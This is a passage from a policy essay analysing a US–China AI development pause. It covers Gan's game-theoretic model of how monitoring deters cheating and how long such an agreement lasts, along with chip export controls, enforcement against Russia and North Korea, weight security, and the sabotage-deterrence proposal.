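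3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This equals 2.5, the payoff from keeping the agreement, when *p* is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. Detection can deter cheating even when it is far from certain, because a country caught cheating loses much more than it would have gained. Four independent methods, each with a 10% chance of exposing a secret project in time, would together have a 34% chance.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay at most that much. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86. That leaves each with a payoff of 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

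A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A 90% chance of detection would require six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 5.2, far more than it gains from the agreement.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

Discovery is useful only if it comes before the cheat catches up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, that takes 12 months. But both countries go on installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that begins later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, although the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed. To find it in time, inspectors must work faster, which costs more:

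| Months into the pause | Months in which to discover cheating | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Payoff left after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months of the agreement, a country that cheated could catch up in 6.9 months, and the burden of monitoring would cancel out the gain of 1.5 that each country gets from cooperating. Beyond that point, both would rather race than keep monitoring. If the cheated country needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

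In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point because a new secret project could no longer catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

The main advantage of a joint pause over a leader pausing alone is that it can last longer. In Gan's simulation, 12 months of joint pause and safety research lower the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 29% if only the leader pauses. A leader pausing alone would have to restart at about that point, but a joint pause could continue. After 24 months of joint pause, the chance falls to 7%, though it is still 79% if the follower's programme continues after the leader has finished.

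The agreement would last longer (25.5 months) if both countries also committed to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because the pause would become safer and cheating less tempting. Stopping the growth of compute would help more, because in this model that growth is the only reason the time for discovery shrinks. But companies use the same chips to serve customers, so they and their users would lose a great deal. Plan A's five-year pause would probably need either a limit on compute growth or much cheaper monitoring.

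### What the 18.9 months depend on

Twelve months is a high estimate of how long China would need to catch up. An estimate of 9.1 months fits China's compute better, and the agreement would then last only 8.0 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement could begin unless monitoring became cheaper. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to discover cheating by the leader. If that time shrinks too, the agreement may last 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

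Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The model also counts catching up with the paused leader as a decisive victory. In the simulation, a follower could cheat undetected for all 36 months and overtake the paused leader, but the leader would then restart and still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat, and an agreement would be easier to keep.

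The threat to restart must also be believable. Fear of catastrophe gives governments a reason to sign an agreement, but too much of it can make this threat unbelievable. In Gan's separate simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, double the figure in the example. A country that believed this and caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its rival would know that, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable. With monitoring at its original cost, the agreement would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

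In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. In practice, openness can endanger a country by showing a rival what to copy or attack, a risk Gan acknowledges but does not model. Racing also remains a stable outcome even when an agreement would be worthwhile, because each country will race if it expects the other to. The model therefore shows when two governments could keep an agreement, without establishing that they would make one.

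### If Russia or North Korea refused

The United States holds about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). China's share would be closer to 8% by Parrack's ratio, but the two countries would still hold more than 80% together. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition of the two could bring in other potential AI developers or hold them back.

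Such a coalition could deny Russia and North Korea new chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. North Korea could mine its own uranium for nuclear weapons, but it cannot make advanced AI chips. The coalition could also stop its members' companies from publishing the weights of stronger models. That might matter most, because Russia and North Korea now depend on models that others have built.

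The coalition could not take back models that people have already downloaded. One of them, Kimi K3, can run on about 20 H100s, only slightly more than the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Russia also has enough chips to break the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Yandex's Chervonenkis computer could reach that limit in about two months at 40% of its theoretical speed. The resulting model would be far behind today's frontier, but Russia could use the machine to test better training methods. The coalition would have to watch for such tests even if it cut off all new chips.

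Enforcement against North Korea would depend heavily on China, its main trading partner. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. China would have to police the chip trade with North Korea more strictly than it has policed other trade with the country. It might do so if it had given up frontier training itself, since it would then have its own reason to stop a neighbour from continuing.

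A state that understood the danger might also not want to build such a system. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builder. Kim Jong Un would gain nothing from a system he could not control, but this would deter him only if he believed that control would fail. A ruler who thinks his own engineers can control it, or who expects to lose power without it, may take the risk. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, since a state can want a better hacking tool because it understands what the tool does. The coalition therefore could not rely only on states understanding the danger, though Russia and North Korea's lack of chips would give it time to persuade them.

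Friendlier countries may resist too. The New Indian Express article points out that every measure for slowing China also slows countries further behind, such as India. The coalition would need help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply essential chips or chipmaking equipment.

### Chip controls and their results

The United States has restricted China's compute without waiting for an agreement. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed a slightly weaker chip, the H800, that Chinese companies could buy legally until the US government tightened the rules in 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

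American policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Chip controls have probably held back China's compute more than its models. American companies have about nine times as much compute as Chinese ones, but their released models are only seven or eight months ahead. Some of the difference in compute would exist without the controls, because American companies spend more. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable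 factor" that could let China close the gap, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from strict controls.

Further controls might delay the follower by several weeks, according to Gan's model. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. The delay would help a leader that wanted to pause, but neither measure stops the follower.

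Smuggling weakens export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Stricter enforcement could reduce that number, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even though the United States had allowed its sale, which left more of the market to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. If it grows, the United States will lose some influence over China's compute. A treaty would also become harder to verify, because inspectors would have to count chips at Chinese factories as well as those foreign companies sold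 to China.

### Guarding the weights

In Gan's model, better security lowers the chance of catastrophe more than chip limits do. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion and used all the time gained for a longer pause, it would fall from 29% to 18%. Either chip limit would lower it only to 24%.

Securing AI models also needs no foreign government's consent and is less provocative than cutting off a rival's supplies. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, wherever the companies were based. This makes open copying harder, but resellers can still hide who their customers are. Protecting model weights from a determined state is much harder. A 2024 RAND study described 38 ways of stealing them.

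A country that stopped developing AI would have to guard its existing models throughout the halt, or a rival could steal them and continue from there. It might also have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings where it keeps those models. Showing inspectors only power use and records of chip activity would reveal fewer secrets than letting them copy files, but it would also make forbidden training harder to recognise.

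### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort they could bomb data centres.

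Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation largely exists already, because data centres are large, vulnerable and hard to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. A state that stopped developing AI could then hold back a rival without the rival's consent, which would make the fourth premise false.

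Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so after a cyberattack they can often resume from the last good copy. Bombs would destroy chips, and replacing those takes much longer than restoring a copy, but the researchers would still know their methods and might have the weights stored elsewhere. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and within a few years Iran had more centrifuges than before. Repeated attacks could cause longer delays, but the risk of war would grow.

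The attacker would also have to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country could make a dangerous advance in AI by improving its methods in an existing data centre. Its rivals might notice too late or attack a project that posed no special danger. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs much of the same information as a treaty, and that information would be harder to get without inspectors.

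China, Russia and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, so an American president would have to convince them that he would risk nuclear war to stop a training run. Threats of limited cyberattacks are more believable, but a rival can defend against those or retaliate in kind. The United States has the most to lose from such exchanges as long as it has the largest data centres and the best models.

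China might also strike first. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the American lead became lasting. Stopping American development would remove that motive, but threatening to sabotage Chinese projects could create another.

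### Whether pressure helps an agreement

Some supporters of pressure see it as preparation for talks. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain more influence in negotiations and more time to manage the risks. They also want the government to speed up work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. Several of the group work at the Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated the effects of distillation.

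Critics think pressure makes agreement less likely. Shultz argues that Amodei's proposals inflame tensions with China, the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to a belief that whichever country first builds something like AGI wins. If Chinese officials conclude that Washington believes this, they have good reason to doubt that it would ever accept a lasting halt. China can also apply pressure. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended the controls after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce.

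Gan's model supports both sides in part. A follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, so inspectors have more time and an agreement lasts longer. But a weaker follower may also expect less from cooperating, which makes cheating more tempting. If its expected share of control falls from 50% to 45%, with everything else unchanged, the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9, and at 40% it lasts 2.9 months. A country that wants its rival to sign therefore has a reason to offer it more than its present strength would justify.

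Chips could be part of that offer. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, so the United States could supply chips it now withholds if China accepted inspectors. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification methods, which the two governments could do before deciding whether to slow down. Selling China more chips before those methods worked would help it catch up sooner and leave the United States with less to offer later.
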